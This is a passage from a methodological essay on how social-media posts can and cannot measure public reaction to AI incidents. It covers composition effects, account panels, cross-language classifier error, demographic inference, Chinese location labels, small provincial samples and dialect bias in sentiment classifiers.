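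An event like this can quickly raise the negative share of posts about AI because people who had been discussing chatbots at work, or not discussing AI at all, start writing about a crime that almost everyone condemns. They may have condemned it just as strongly in July. Adjusting for topic and search term removes this effect by comparing deepfake posts with other deepfake posts. After this adjustment, the researchers found no general shift in stance.

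To check whether the surge had distorted the trends in topics, they also repeated the analysis leaving out, in turn, August, the last three days of August, posts found by searching for "deepfake", and everything after June. The estimates for the less certain topics kept the same direction, but the apparent growth in posts about fairness and ethics depended partly on those late events.

The stance result is less informative about the surge itself. The model seems to fit one trend across 20 months, so a sudden change in the last few days, such as deepfake posts becoming harsher on AI, would barely affect it. A direct comparison would need enough deepfake posts from before the scandal. The collection also stopped on 1 September, while the discussion was still going on.

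Much of the hostility had little to do with AI. *Negotiating feminist solidarity amid digital nationalism* (Yang and Hu, 2025) covers 28 posts by leading contributors to four hashtags about the scandal, each with 50 to 100 million views. Some nationalist users accused South Korean women of disliking China or mocked Chinese feminists for supporting them. One jokingly begged North Korea's leader to march south and rescue the women. The sample is too small and selective to show how common such posts were, but a tracker based on tone would probably count many of them as negative reactions to deepfakes.

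### Is a change of speakers a reaction too?

A fair objection is that these adjustments remove part of what the analyst wants to know. If illustrators who have never posted about AI start complaining about it, that is a public reaction, and a company or regulator would be wrong to dismiss it as a statistical artefact. Likewise, people who switch from posting about productivity to posting about fake sexual images have reacted to something, even if their opinion of each topic hasn't changed.

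In *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016) studied searches and tweets that mentioned Barack Obama or Mitt Romney during the 2012 US election campaign. They found that the mix of people taking part changed most around major events, just when analysts most want a quick reading of opinion. What people posted changed too, from sharing links and other content to giving their own comments. In a survey, this would be like asking different people different questions each day. But posts do reliably show whether a person is interested in the subject, and Diaz and colleagues suggest that researchers treat interest and participation as results in their own right.

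I think the objection is right about what to report, but it doesn't justify the usual headline that people have turned against AI. More critics may be speaking up, which calls for a different response. If the total rose because illustrators joined in, it may fall again when they lose interest, and the company can talk to them about copyright. If existing users have turned against AI, the company may be about to lose them. An analyst can publish the raw total alongside the number of new accounts and an estimate that holds the mix of people and topics constant, so that readers can tell which happened.

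Newcomers may also have changed their minds before they posted. Someone who liked robotaxis, saw one hit a pedestrian and then posted about them for the first time, in anger, counts as a new poster even though the crash changed their mind. A change in who is posting can therefore occur alongside a real change in public opinion. Posts alone can't show whether people who had never mentioned the subject before changed their minds.

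### Following the same accounts

For people who had mentioned it, the obvious solution is to compare each account with itself. Suppose an analyst finds 1,000 accounts that posted about robotaxis in the six months before a crash, 200 of them negatively, and then looks at what they posted in the month after it:

| Before the crash | Negative afterwards | Not negative afterwards | Silent afterwards |
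|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (200 accounts) | 110 | 10 | 80 |
| Not negative (800 accounts) | 30 | 150 | 620 |

The negative share rises from 20% of accounts to 47% (140 out of 300). Of those 300 accounts, 120 (40%) were already negative before the crash. No new accounts joined, so 20 points of the rise are a composition effect caused by other accounts going quiet. The other 7 points come from people whose posts became more critical.

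*Political Honeymoon Effect on Social Media* (2022) found something similar in real data. The study tracked individual Twitter users before and after changes of prime minister in Japan. The public mood seemed to improve under a new prime minister largely because one set of users had replaced another.

With enough posts per account, researchers can also measure each person against their own average. *Weather impacts expressed sentiment* (2017) did this for 365,476 Twitter users who had posted on more than a quarter of the days studied. The comparison removes every fixed difference between people, such as a generally gloomy temperament, which is present on sunny and rainy days alike. But it covers only frequent posters, who may react differently from someone who posts about AI once a year.

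Unlike pollsters, analysts can assemble such a panel after an unexpected event, because the earlier posts already exist. But they should choose accounts by their activity long before the event, not because they were unusually enthusiastic or angry. People at an extreme tend to return to their usual level, so a panel of people who posted the most excited tweets in ChatGPT's first week would probably seem disappointed by January whatever had happened. *In the mood* (2016), a study of Twitter communities, warns of this bias. It also found that communities with more negative sentiment tended to lose more of their users, so the accounts that remain in a panel may be more cheerful than those that left.

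Labelling errors are a bigger problem when counting individual changes of mind than when counting totals. If a two-way classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will label 18% of accounts differently the second time even though their views haven't changed. Among the 300 accounts that posted both times in the example, that would be 54 apparent changes of mind, more than the 40 in the table. The net rise of 20 negative accounts is more trustworthy if errors in the two directions cancel out. Someone should still read a person's posts before reporting that they changed their mind.

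Repeated surveys can follow people who don't post. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) questioned the same 114 people three times over more than a year. Their average score for positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. They had mostly come to feel less strongly about AI in either direction, but subtracting the negative score from the positive one would suggest that they had warmed to it slightly.

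Groups that analysts treat as fixed sceptics can change too. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters' attitudes to generative AI from 2021. Their willingness to learn to use it fell from 2.29 to 1.73 as the tools became more visible. Their attitudes reached a low in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, but were generally positive by 2025. An analyst who assumed in 2025 that painters still felt as they had in 2022 would have expected overall sentiment to become more negative if more of them joined a discussion of AI, and would probably have been wrong.

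## Can reactions be compared across countries?

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice and newspapers around the world report it. A tracker classifies 31% of posts about the incident in country A as negative, and about 42% in country B. Identical opinions can produce both figures, though readers would probably conclude that people in B are angrier.

### Equal opinions, unequal scores

Suppose 30% of the posts in both country A and country B really are negative. The countries use different languages, and the classifier catches 80% of the negative posts in each (s in the earlier formula). But c, the share of other posts that it correctly leaves out, is 0.90 in A's language and 0.75 in B's. False alarms therefore add 7 percentage points in A and 17.5 in B to the 24 points from correctly flagged posts.

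| Case | True negative share | c | Tracker shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 0.90 | 31% |
| Country B | 30% | 0.75 | 41.5% |
| Country A, if opinion there is worse | 40% | 0.90 | 38% |

In the last row, A has more critics than B but gets the better score. Analysts can correct this by using each language's own error rates in the correction formula, which requires a validation sample in each language and coders who apply the same rules.

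Perspective, a tool for scoring how toxic comments are, rates German comments as more toxic than equivalent English ones, according to evidence cited in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (Ikram and Haig, 2026). Ikram and Haig argue that changing platform can have a similar effect, much as people answer the same survey question differently by phone and on paper. In their simulation, an index that took several platforms' scores at face value had the wrong sign on nearly a quarter of days, for example showing net approval when the true balance was negative. Adjusting for how each platform distorted the scores reduced this to under one day in sixty. The simulation used one set of assumptions, so it doesn't show how often real indexes go wrong. Ikram and Haig also cite a case where most of the models tested worked about equally well on people's Facebook posts and their text messages.

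Comparing reactions across countries requires more than matching error rates. The event and the news coverage of it must also be the same. The Xiaomi SU7 crash in Anhui was a major story in China, but a German who heard about it probably read a short report about a car that wasn't on sale in Germany. The platforms must attract similar users, since a site that everyone uses in one country may appeal mainly to journalists and programmers in another. Search terms must find the same kinds of posts. Searching for "Apollo Go" would find posts by English-speaking investors but miss those by Chinese users who call the cars radishes. Coders in each country must also apply labels the same way, for example by agreeing on whether a prayer for crash victims is positive or neutral.

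### Sarcasm on X and fear on Weibo

The most direct recent comparison of X and Weibo fails several of these conditions. *Public Emotional and Thematic Responses to Major Emergencies on Social Media, 2024-2025* (Guo, Fan and Guo, 2026) compares 19,813 comments from X with 6,536 from Weibo. The comments concern earthquakes, floods, fires, plane crashes and similar emergencies in 2024, not AI incidents. The study is still relevant because its method and its cultural explanation could easily be applied to an AI incident.

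A multilingual model assigned nine labels. The shares below are recalculated from the published counts.

| Label | Weibo | X |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1% | 40% |
| Worried | 0.3% | 14% |
| Negative | 20% | 1% |
| Anger | 10% | 2% |
| Fear | 17% | 10% |
| Sad | 8% | 8% |
| Surprise | 20% | 8% |
| Positive | 17% | 9% |
| Neutral | 6% | 8% |

The paper reports that 43.49% of labels on X were for sarcasm, but its percentages for X add up to 109% because the printed total of 21,600 labels leaves out the 1,913 for surprise. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 55 for sarcasm, meaning that the ratio of sarcastic labels to all other labels was 55 times as high on X as on Weibo. With the full total, the odds ratio is about 48.

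Guo and colleagues use Hofstede's framework to attribute such gaps to culture. They argue that people in individualist countries with low power distance feel free to mock institutions, while Weibo users express shared fear and pray for victims. Some evidence beyond the label counts supports this. Weibo comments clustered around words such as "safety" and "pray", and two people who independently matched a set of comments to the cultural categories agreed well (a kappa of 0.82). Earlier studies of disasters in China also found many expressions of solidarity. Some of the sarcasm gap is probably real, because only large labelling errors could explain all of it. If 10% of comments on both platforms were sarcastic, the model would have had to miss about six in seven of them on Weibo and wrongly label a third of the other comments on X as sarcastic.

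Other gaps are more likely to come from the labels. "Negative" overlaps with fear, anger, sadness, worry and most sarcasm, so a model could label a complaint "negative" in Chinese and "worried" in English. The six unpleasant labels together make up 57% on Weibo and 75% on X, an odds ratio of only 2.3. Without sarcasm, the shares are 56% and 35%. Which platform has the larger share of unpleasant reactions therefore depends on whether sarcasm is counted, and the researchers warn that the sarcasm label may be unreliable.

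The model also seems to have behaved differently on the two platforms. It scored each comment for every emotion and assigned a label if the score passed a cut-off, which ranged from 0.10 for surprise to 0.30 for negative. This produced about 1.2 labels per comment on X but only 0.85 on Weibo, so many Weibo comments either got no label or dropped out of the analysis. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 78%, with no separate figures for Chinese and English. Two coders checked 300 comments and reached a kappa of 0.88, but that measures their agreement with each other. Only 150 of those comments came from Weibo, and the model would have labelled about two of these sarcastic, which is far too few to tell whether it was missing Chinese sarcasm.

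Comparing Weibo with X does not compare China with the individualist West, because the main topics on X include Spanish, Portuguese and Indonesian words and cover wildfires in Portugal, a volcano in Indonesia, a bus fire in Thailand and a gas explosion in Nairobi. Indonesia is strongly collectivist in Hofstede's framework. The events also differ, since several of the main Weibo topics are about heavy rain. People may well be more sarcastic about a government's response to a fire than about a storm, whatever their culture.

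Two results contradict the theory. Guo and colleagues link worry to Weibo and anger to X, but their model found worry mostly on X and a larger share of anger on Weibo. They also attribute fear on Weibo to China's high uncertainty avoidance. But Hofstede's published scores are 30 for China and 46 for the United States, which means China is more comfortable with uncertainty.

*Cross-Platform Information Flow and Multilingual Text Analysis* (2023) offers a rival explanation, based on Chinese and English posts about a single event, a violent attack in a restaurant in China. The ratio of criticism to support was higher on Twitter than on Weibo. Weibo users focused more on local government, and Twitter users more on the national state. The study attributes these differences mainly to Chinese censorship and the barriers it puts between users inside and outside the country. Comparing Weibo posts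 with Chinese-language posts on X about the same event would remove the difference in language, although Chinese speakers on X would still be an unusual group.

### Fourteen languages on Twitter

The largest multilingual study of reactions to AI is *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), in which Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues collected 6.86 million tweets about ChatGPT, Midjourney and similar tools, posted by 2.3 million users between June 2020 and May 2023. They scored sentiment from −1 to +1, using a separate model for each of 14 languages. They then compared each language's score with the average for 50,000 random tweets in the same language, rather than comparing raw scores across languages.

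| Language | Tweets about chatbots | Random tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| English | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Korean | +0.20 | +0.28 | −0.08 |
| Chinese | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| Japanese | +0.06 | +0.26 | −0.20 |
| Dutch | +0.12 | +0.53 | −0.41 |
| Russian | −0.04 | +0.38 | −0.42 |
| Italian | −0.60 | −0.05 | −0.55 |

Korean tweets about chatbots had the highest raw score of the 14 languages, but they were less positive than Korean tweets in general. Random tweets scored +0.53 in Dutch and −0.28 in Spanish, a gap that is probably due more to the sentiment models than to the speakers' moods.

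Subtracting the baseline corrects for a model's general tendency to score high or low, but not for mistakes that differ between tweets about technology and tweets about other subjects. Some of the models also had no neutral label for tweets that only reported news. Murayama and colleagues checked each model on just 50 tweets and found accuracies from 0.66 for Russian to 0.88 for Japanese and Chinese, with margins of error of roughly 9 to 13 percentage points. English and French speakers scored as more positive than usual about every type of tool, and Japanese, Chinese and Russian speakers as less positive. Given these limits, that pattern is plausible but uncertain, and the size of the gaps is even less certain.

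Changes within a language are easier to interpret, since the same model scores the posts before and after. Sentiment fell in several European languages on 29 March 2023, when newspapers were reporting an open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development. Murayama and colleagues link the fall to Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but Italy's regulator announced the ban on 31 March, so the letter fits the date better. The ban may have prolonged the decline, but it can't explain why Italian scores were so low overall, because they had been around −0.5 since ChatGPT's release.

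The tweets are also grouped by language rather than country, so the Spanish group includes tweets from Mexico and Argentina as well as Spain. China blocks X, so people who tweet in Chinese mostly live elsewhere or use software to get around the block. Over 40% of the Chinese-language accounts were less than three years old, an unusually high share.

### Translate the posts, or use a multilingual model?

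An analyst can translate every post into English and use one model instead of 14. This gives the coders a common text to label, but translation can remove evidence they need. "The radish is blocking the junction again" makes little sense to a coder who doesn't know that "the radish" is a nickname, and translation software may turn a sarcastic idiom into sincere praise. The classifier's error rate on the translated posts will therefore still vary by language.

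Murayama and colleagues tested translation for finding topics, but not for measuring sentiment. After translating the tweets, they found topics that many languages shared, such as Italy's ban and the use of AI in search engines. When they applied a multilingual model to the original tweets, they found mostly topics specific to one language. The choice of method would therefore determine whether an analyst reported one global conversation or 14 separate ones.

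Multilingual models such as the one Guo and colleagues used are trained on text in many languages, so they need no translation. Using one model for every language doesn't make its error rates equal, since it has usually been trained on far more English than Indonesian. Rauchfleisch and colleagues rejected ready-made classifiers partly because these typically performed poorly on multilingual text. They instead prompted a GPT model, which earlier research had found better at the task.

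Researchers who prompt a model must choose which language to write the instructions in, and the choice may affect the results. Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, asked GPT-3.5 the same 533 political questions in English and simplified Chinese. The English and Chinese answers were consistent for 73% of the questions about China, compared with 85% for a set of science questions. In 58 of the 73 inconsistent pairs about China, the Chinese answer presented the country more favourably. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average tone of answers about China's problems was −0.16 in Chinese and −0.56 in English. For questions about the United States, the averages were almost identical (−0.32 and −0.33). Zhou and Zhang suspect that Chinese censorship had shaped the text the model learned from.

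GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but language still seems to matter. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026) examined what AI systems wrote about brands in twelve European languages. Answers in Estonian and Lithuanian were the most positive, and those in English and German were the most critical. The language of the question explained about 8% of the variation in tone, more than the choice of AI system did. A multilingual classifier measured tone, so some of the difference could come from the classifier.

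Both studies examined models' own answers rather than how they label other people's posts. A model that gives a more favourable account of China in Chinese might still recognise an angry post about Baidu, but it might be less likely to label a vague complaint as criticism of the government. Analysts can test for this by having the model label the same few hundred posts once with instructions in each language, then comparing each set of labels with those of bilingual coders.

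### Which country is a user in?

Even with perfect labels, the analyst has to assign each post to a country. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (Abbonato, 2024) started from national newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. It collected tweets by people who had liked, shared or replied to the newspapers' tweets about technology, and by accounts connected to those people. This produced about 90,000 tweets by 25,000 users from 2006 to 2019. The method finds people who follow the news, and some of them may live outside the country of the newspaper they read.

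Tweets that a multilingual model classified as positive became more common in Spain and the Netherlands, while those it classified as negative stayed fairly rare in most of the six countries. But the tweets cover robots, blockchain, virtual reality and other technologies as well as AI, and the mix varies by country. "Robot" appeared in 79% of Dutch tweets and 22% of German ones. The search terms may explain part of that gap, because the German list contains "robot" while Germans usually write "Roboter". If the search matched only whole words, it missed most German tweets about robots. About half of the German and British tweets mentioned blockchain, so their tone may partly reflect the price of Bitcoin.

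In the most recent of these studies, *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, Wass, Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label 388,009 English posts on X from 2023 about AI in health. They used profile information to group users by World Health Organization region, but 40% of the posts came from people who gave no location. Overall, 65% of posts were positive. The share was highest in the Eastern Mediterranean region (74%), followed by South-East Asia (68%), and lowest in the Western Pacific (60%).

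Using only English posts avoids differences in error rates between languages but leaves out most of the public in many countries. The Eastern Mediterranean score is based on 6,375 posts, with the United Arab Emirates among the main sources. Posts about the technology industry, including direct marketing, were also most common in that region, so its high score could reflect how many companies in the Gulf promote AI in English. The researchers tested the model's sentiment labels on 150 posts, with an F1 of 0.71, and did not test each region separately, so gaps of a few points between regions are hard to trust even though the sample is large enough to make them statistically significant.

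### Do surveys rank countries the same way?

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same question. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. The researchers hired specialists to find words that would be hard to translate and wrote rules for translating each question. Few studies of social media posts check as carefully whether their labels mean the same thing in each language.

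The regional rankings from surveys and posts agree in part. Kelley and colleagues cite the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which people in Asia were more favourable to AI than people in Western countries. The health posts show a similar pattern. South-East Asia, where many of the posts came from India, scored higher than Europe and the Americas. The Western Pacific's low score may also fit this pattern, because Wass and colleagues note that posts from that region came mostly from Western countries. They compare their overall figure of 65% with a similar result from a 2023 global survey, in which 58% of patients were positive about AI in health care.

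The ranking by language matches survey results less well. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. The share of adults who were mainly concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at half, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Italian also ranked low in the Twitter study. But English was one of only two languages in which tweets about chatbots were more positive than usual, while those in Korean were slightly less positive than usual. Opinion may have changed between 2023 and 2025, and many people who tweet in English are not American. Early tweets about ChatGPT also probably came from people who were unusually keen on it.

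Surveys have their own distortions, so a mismatch between surveys and posts doesn't prove that the posts are wrong. If people in two countries are equally worried about AI, but those in one tend to avoid the ends of a scale, a chart of people who are "very worried" would make that country look calmer. Kelley and colleagues warn that Indian survey panels are known for giving socially desirable answers, so India's optimism about AI may be exaggerated. Their Indian sample was also 70% male with an average age of 30, while the American one was 49% male with an average age of 44. Age and gender could therefore explain some of the difference between the two countries.

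*Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared indicators based on about 10 billion location-tagged tweets, covering 61 countries, with two large international surveys. The subject was well-being rather than AI. Agreement between the two sources varied by topic and tended to be stronger where the tweets and survey questions measured similar things. A survey question about AI in daily life and a week of posts about one chatbot's mistake measure quite different things, so the two could rank countries differently even if both were accurate.

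## Can posts show how demographic groups differ?

After an AI incident, a company may want to know whether women, older people or taxi drivers reacted differently from everyone else. Posts rarely include the author's gender, age or job, so an analyst has to find these details elsewhere or guess them. Wrong guesses add to the errors the classifier makes in labeling the posts' sentiment.

### Profiles, names and photographs

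The safest source of demographic data is what users state about themselves. Weibo profiles have fields for gender and birthday, but many people leave the birthday blank or invent one. In the nine-year study of posts about self-driving cars, almost half the individual users gave no usable age. Comparisons between age groups leave out these users, who may differ from the rest, for instance by caring more about privacy.

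Some users also list a job. Chinese rules require any occupation listed in a profile to be real, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Provisions on Internet User Account Information*. That may reduce false claims, but it doesn't reveal the jobs of users who don't list one. An illustrator looking for commissions has a reason to list their job, while a warehouse worker usually doesn't.

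*Polarization by Default* (2026) limited its demographic analysis to X because X profiles include short biographies and Reddit has no equivalent. Without biographies, its language models could detect minority status for only about 30% of authors. Much of the evidence on public reaction to frontier AI comes from Reddit, where analysts have little basis for comparing demographic groups.

When users don't state a trait such as gender, software can guess it from their names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested this on 10,000 Chinese given names written in Roman letters. Genderize.io, a standard tool, labelled 79% of the names and chose the more common gender for 70% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled only 8% but was correct for 85% of those. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous names, so even choosing the more common gender every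 time would misidentify about one person in five. Chinese characters give more clues to gender than Roman letters, but many Weibo users go by nicknames, which may give none.

Error rates measured in one population are a poor guide to error rates in another. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a review of name-based inference, cites overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool.

Photographs help infer traits that names don't reveal. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-5 could infer gender well from names on X, but not age or race. Biographies and tweets improved its guesses, and adding pictures made them most accurate. A profile picture of a cat or a cartoon doesn't show what the user looks like.

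Guessing people's demographic groups from their posts alone is much harder. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed post authors' race with 79% accuracy, but 79% of them were White, so guessing "White" every time would have done as well. Claude correctly identified 96% of White authors and did little better than chance on everyone else.

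Guessing authors' demographics from their text can also easily create a false difference between groups. Suppose software labels authors as men when they write about engines and code. If people who write about those topics like robotaxis more than other people do, the analyst will find that men like robotaxis more than women do, even if men and women hold the same views.

### How wrong labels change a gap

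Random errors in classifying gender usually shrink the measured difference between men and women. Suppose men and women write equal numbers of posts, and 40% of the men's and 20% of the women's are negative. If the software gets the gender wrong for 20% of each group's posts, the posts it assigns to men will be 36% negative (0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 20%) and those it assigns to women will be 24% negative. The measured gap falls from 20 percentage points to 12.

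Pipal and colleagues measured the same effect using 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records race and party. In their sample, 73% of Black voters and 20% of White voters were registered Democrats. When the researchers treated each tool's best guess as the voter's race, this gap shrank by between 36% and 65%.

Missing labels caused a different error. For about half the voters, Haiku either refused to give a label or answered "Unknown". It answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but with Haiku's labels, the difference was 10.3 years.

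Classification errors can also exaggerate a gap between groups when they depend on how people live. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, studied software that infers American voters' race from their names and locations. It classified 65% of Asian men correctly but 55% of Asian women, partly because many women take the surname of a husband of another race. These women also differ politically from other Asian women, and the software tends to leave them out of the Asian group.

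BIRDiE is a statistical method that uses probabilities of race instead of a single guess. In Pipal and colleagues' test, it came within about three points of the true gap in party registration. But it assumes that surnames are unrelated to politics once race and location are known. Married surnames violate that assumption, and Dasanaike found that the method nearly doubled the gender gap in partisanship among Asian voters.

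### Location labels on Chinese platforms

Chinese platforms show one trait, location, for almost every user. Weibo began showing where users were posting from on 28 April 2022, after a trial on posts about the war in Ukraine and COVID-19. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the question-and-answer site Zhihu announced location labels that users could not turn off, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese social media to display user locations based on IP address*. National rules made location labels on account pages compulsory from 1 August 2022. The labels show the province for users in China and the country or region for those abroad.

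The label records where someone connects to the internet, which may not be where they come from. A taxi driver from Gansu who works in Guangdong appears as a Guangdong user. Software that disguises a user's location seems to be a small problem. In *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, Yang and Xu (2025) found that fewer than 1% of users changed labels during their three-week study.

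The location labels also changed who commented, which is a bigger problem. Yang and Xu were already collecting the most prominent comments under 165 government and media accounts when Weibo introduced the labels. For about 12 hours, a glitch showed locations on older comments, so the researchers could compare commenters before and after the change. On posts that mentioned a province, comments from people elsewhere in China fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post. Comments from within the province fell too, from 1.85 to 0.15, but recovered sooner.

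Outsiders had written a disproportionate share of the criticism, so criticism also fell as a proportion of the discussion. Yang and Xu attribute the outsiders' withdrawal mainly to hostile replies about their home provinces. The data end on 9 May 2022, and users may have adapted since. But if a robotaxi crashed in Wuhan and critics in other provinces still kept quiet for this reason, a map of sentiment by province would make those provinces look calmer than they were.

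### What twenty posts can support

The Apollo Go study from July 2024 includes maps of reactions by province. Wang and colleagues describe Xinjiang and Qinghai as optimistic about the robotaxis, and Tibet and Gansu as worried about the effect on taxi drivers. They give post counts for only the ten provinces with the most posts, and none of these four is among them.

Counts outside the ten busiest provinces must have been small before July. Those ten account for 1,594 posts from January to June. If these are among the 1,771 posts that the model classified for those months, only 177 came from abroad and the other 21 provincial regions of mainland China, an average of at most about eight per region. There were many more posts in July, but Tibet has only about one in 390 of China's people. At the national posting rate, it would have contributed about 50 of the 21,368 posts classified over the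 whole period.

Suppose a province has 20 posts and the model labels ten negative. The negative share is 50%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The national share was about 33%, so the province's true share could be close to the national one or about twice as high.

A map with many provinces that have few posts will also show extremes by chance. If 33% of posts were negative in every province, a sample of 20 posts from one province would have a 9% chance of being at least half negative. With ten such provinces, there is about a 60% chance that at least one would appear that negative. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 340 posts per province.

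Even those calculations assume that each post came from a different person and that every label is right, but this classifier was often wrong. The maps therefore give little reason to think that people in Tibet were more worried than people in Qinghai. Xinjiang may have had enough posts for a useful estimate, since the paper reports unusually high interest there in July, but readers can't check this without a published count.

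### Regions don't have opinions

A larger sample makes a provincial average more precise without revealing which people hold which views. In the following invented example, graduates are more critical of robotaxis than other people in both provinces:

| Province | Graduates' share of posts | Negative share, graduates | Negative share, others | Negative share, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 50% | 52% |
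| B | 60% | 40% | 30% | 36% |

Province B has more graduates and fewer negative posts, but these provincial totals don't show that education makes people favour robotaxis, because B may just have better robotaxis. Treating a pattern among regions as a pattern among people is called the ecological fallacy.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) risk this error in *Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy*, which analyzes 203,553 Douyin comments on videos about relations between China and the United States. The share of comments negative toward the United States ranged from 42% in Shaanxi to 51% in Hunan. The researchers compared sentiment with each province's income, ethnic make-up and internet access, and suggested that people in richer, better-connected places are more tolerant because they meet more varied views. But the researchers had no information on any commenter's income or contacts.

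Even the direction of the paper's result is unclear. It mostly reports that richer provinces were less negative, but one sentence in its conclusion states the opposite. The paper also describes coding negative comments as 1 and positive ones as 3, so the negative coefficient for the richest provinces would normally mean that their comments were more negative.

### Nine AI topics on three platforms

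The same fallacy affects a claim in the abstract of *Public emotions on Internet* (2023), that age and education were negatively related to positive sentiment about generative AI among Douyin users in China. The study covers nine topics on Weibo, Douyin and the video site Bilibili. Four are uses of AI (painting, music, writing and translation) and five are products, including ChatGPT and Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

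The researchers did not know the age or education of the people who commented. They compared each platform's average score with the general make-up of its users:

| Platform | Average score (−1 to +1) | Users with at least a bachelor's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | +0.116 | 80% |
| Weibo | +0.027 | more than half |
| Douyin | −0.042 | 28.6% |

The platform with the fewest graduates was the most negative, the opposite of what the abstract suggests about education. The evidence on age fits the abstract a little better, since about 75% of Bilibili's users were 25 or younger and it had the highest score. But Weibo and Douyin had similar age profiles and different scores, so the age pattern depends on Bilibili alone. Three platforms are too few to separate the effects of age, education and the kinds of videos and posts each site promotes.

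The score is hard to interpret. The researchers rated the tone of comments with SnowNLP, a Chinese text-analysis program trained on shopping reviews, then multiplied the average by measures of engagement and trust. They expressed each post's engagement as a fraction of the most popular post's, so if one post attracts most of the attention, the others score close to zero however strongly people feel. On Weibo, 82% of posts received no comments, so the platform's low average score may reflect concentrated attention more than lukewarm opinions.

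### Thirty occupations on Twitter

In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues analysed 3,065,972 English tweets about tools such as ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot, written by 1,082,092 users from January 2019 to March 2023. They searched the users' biographies for job titles and kept the 30 most common occupations.

A fine-tuned model scored each tweet's tone, with an F1 of 0.77 on 99 tweets the researchers had checked. They averaged the scores for each user before averaging across an occupation, so that frequent posters didn't count for more. They then compared each occupation's average with its usual tone, estimated from a random sample of tweets. This comparison matters for lawyers, whose tweets were less positive than most in general but relatively positive about AI.

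People in most occupations tweeted more positively about generative AI than about other subjects. Product managers, data scientists and traders were among the most favourable, and illustrators were by far the most negative. Many illustrators and artists objected that companies had trained image generators on their work without permission. The gap for illustrators is more convincing than a difference of a few points between, say, teachers and salespeople, because it is large and the tweets show the reason for it. However, the finding covers only illustrators who gave their occupation in their biography and tweeted about AI.

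Miyazaki and colleagues also report that occupations more exposed to AI were more positive about it. The correlation was 0.71 when exposure scores came from a survey about job tasks. Judging by the published p-values, it was calculated from 16 occupations. Without illustrators, the correlation drops to 0.47 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. With another exposure measure, based on patents, it was 0.26 and could easily be due to chance. Even a strong correlation across occupations would not show that, within each occupation, the workers most exposed to AI were the most positive about it.

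### When a classifier misreads one group

Comparing demographic groups through their posts has been difficult so far because it is hard to know who wrote a post. Classifiers can also score the same opinion differently depending on who expresses it or who is mentioned.

Early tests of sentiment analysis systems changed one detail of a sentence and kept the rest the same. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built 8,640 English sentences from templates, swapping, for example, "my son" for "my daughter" or a name common among White Americans for one common among Black Americans. Most of the 219 systems consistently gave sentences about one gender or race slightly higher scores for an emotion. Many rated sentences with names common among Black Americans as angrier or sadder.

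*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) found that, across 15 tools, sentences with words for "young" were 66% more likely to score as positive than otherwise identical sentences with words for "old". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

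Language models have replaced most of those systems, but dialect can still change their labels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on posts in African American English and their Standard English translations. Translation can alter a post's meaning, so the study also translated the posts back and excluded those whose label changed between the two African American English versions. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of the remaining posts still got a different sentiment label in Standard English. These figures include changes in either direction, so they don't show how much more negative one group would appear.

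How an analyst presents posts to a model can also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge traits from matched tweets in the two dialects. Several gaps widened when the models saw both versions together. The study did not measure sentiment, but it gives a reason to label posts one at a time.

Unequal error rates can create a false gap between age groups, just as they can between languages. Suppose older and younger users each write 1,000 posts about a chatbot, and 300 of each group's posts are negative. The younger users rely more on sarcasm and new slang, so the classifier misses more of their complaints:

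| Group | Negative posts caught | Other posts wrongly labelled negative | Share the tracker shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 255 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 32.5% |
| Younger | 165 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 20% |

The tracker shows a generation gap of 12.5 points where none exists. If the software also assigns 20% of each group to the wrong age group, the gap shrinks to 7.5 points but is still false. The analyst needs both a validation sample from each group, labelled by people who know its slang or dialect, and a check of the age labels against ages that users have confirmed.

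### Consent and profiling

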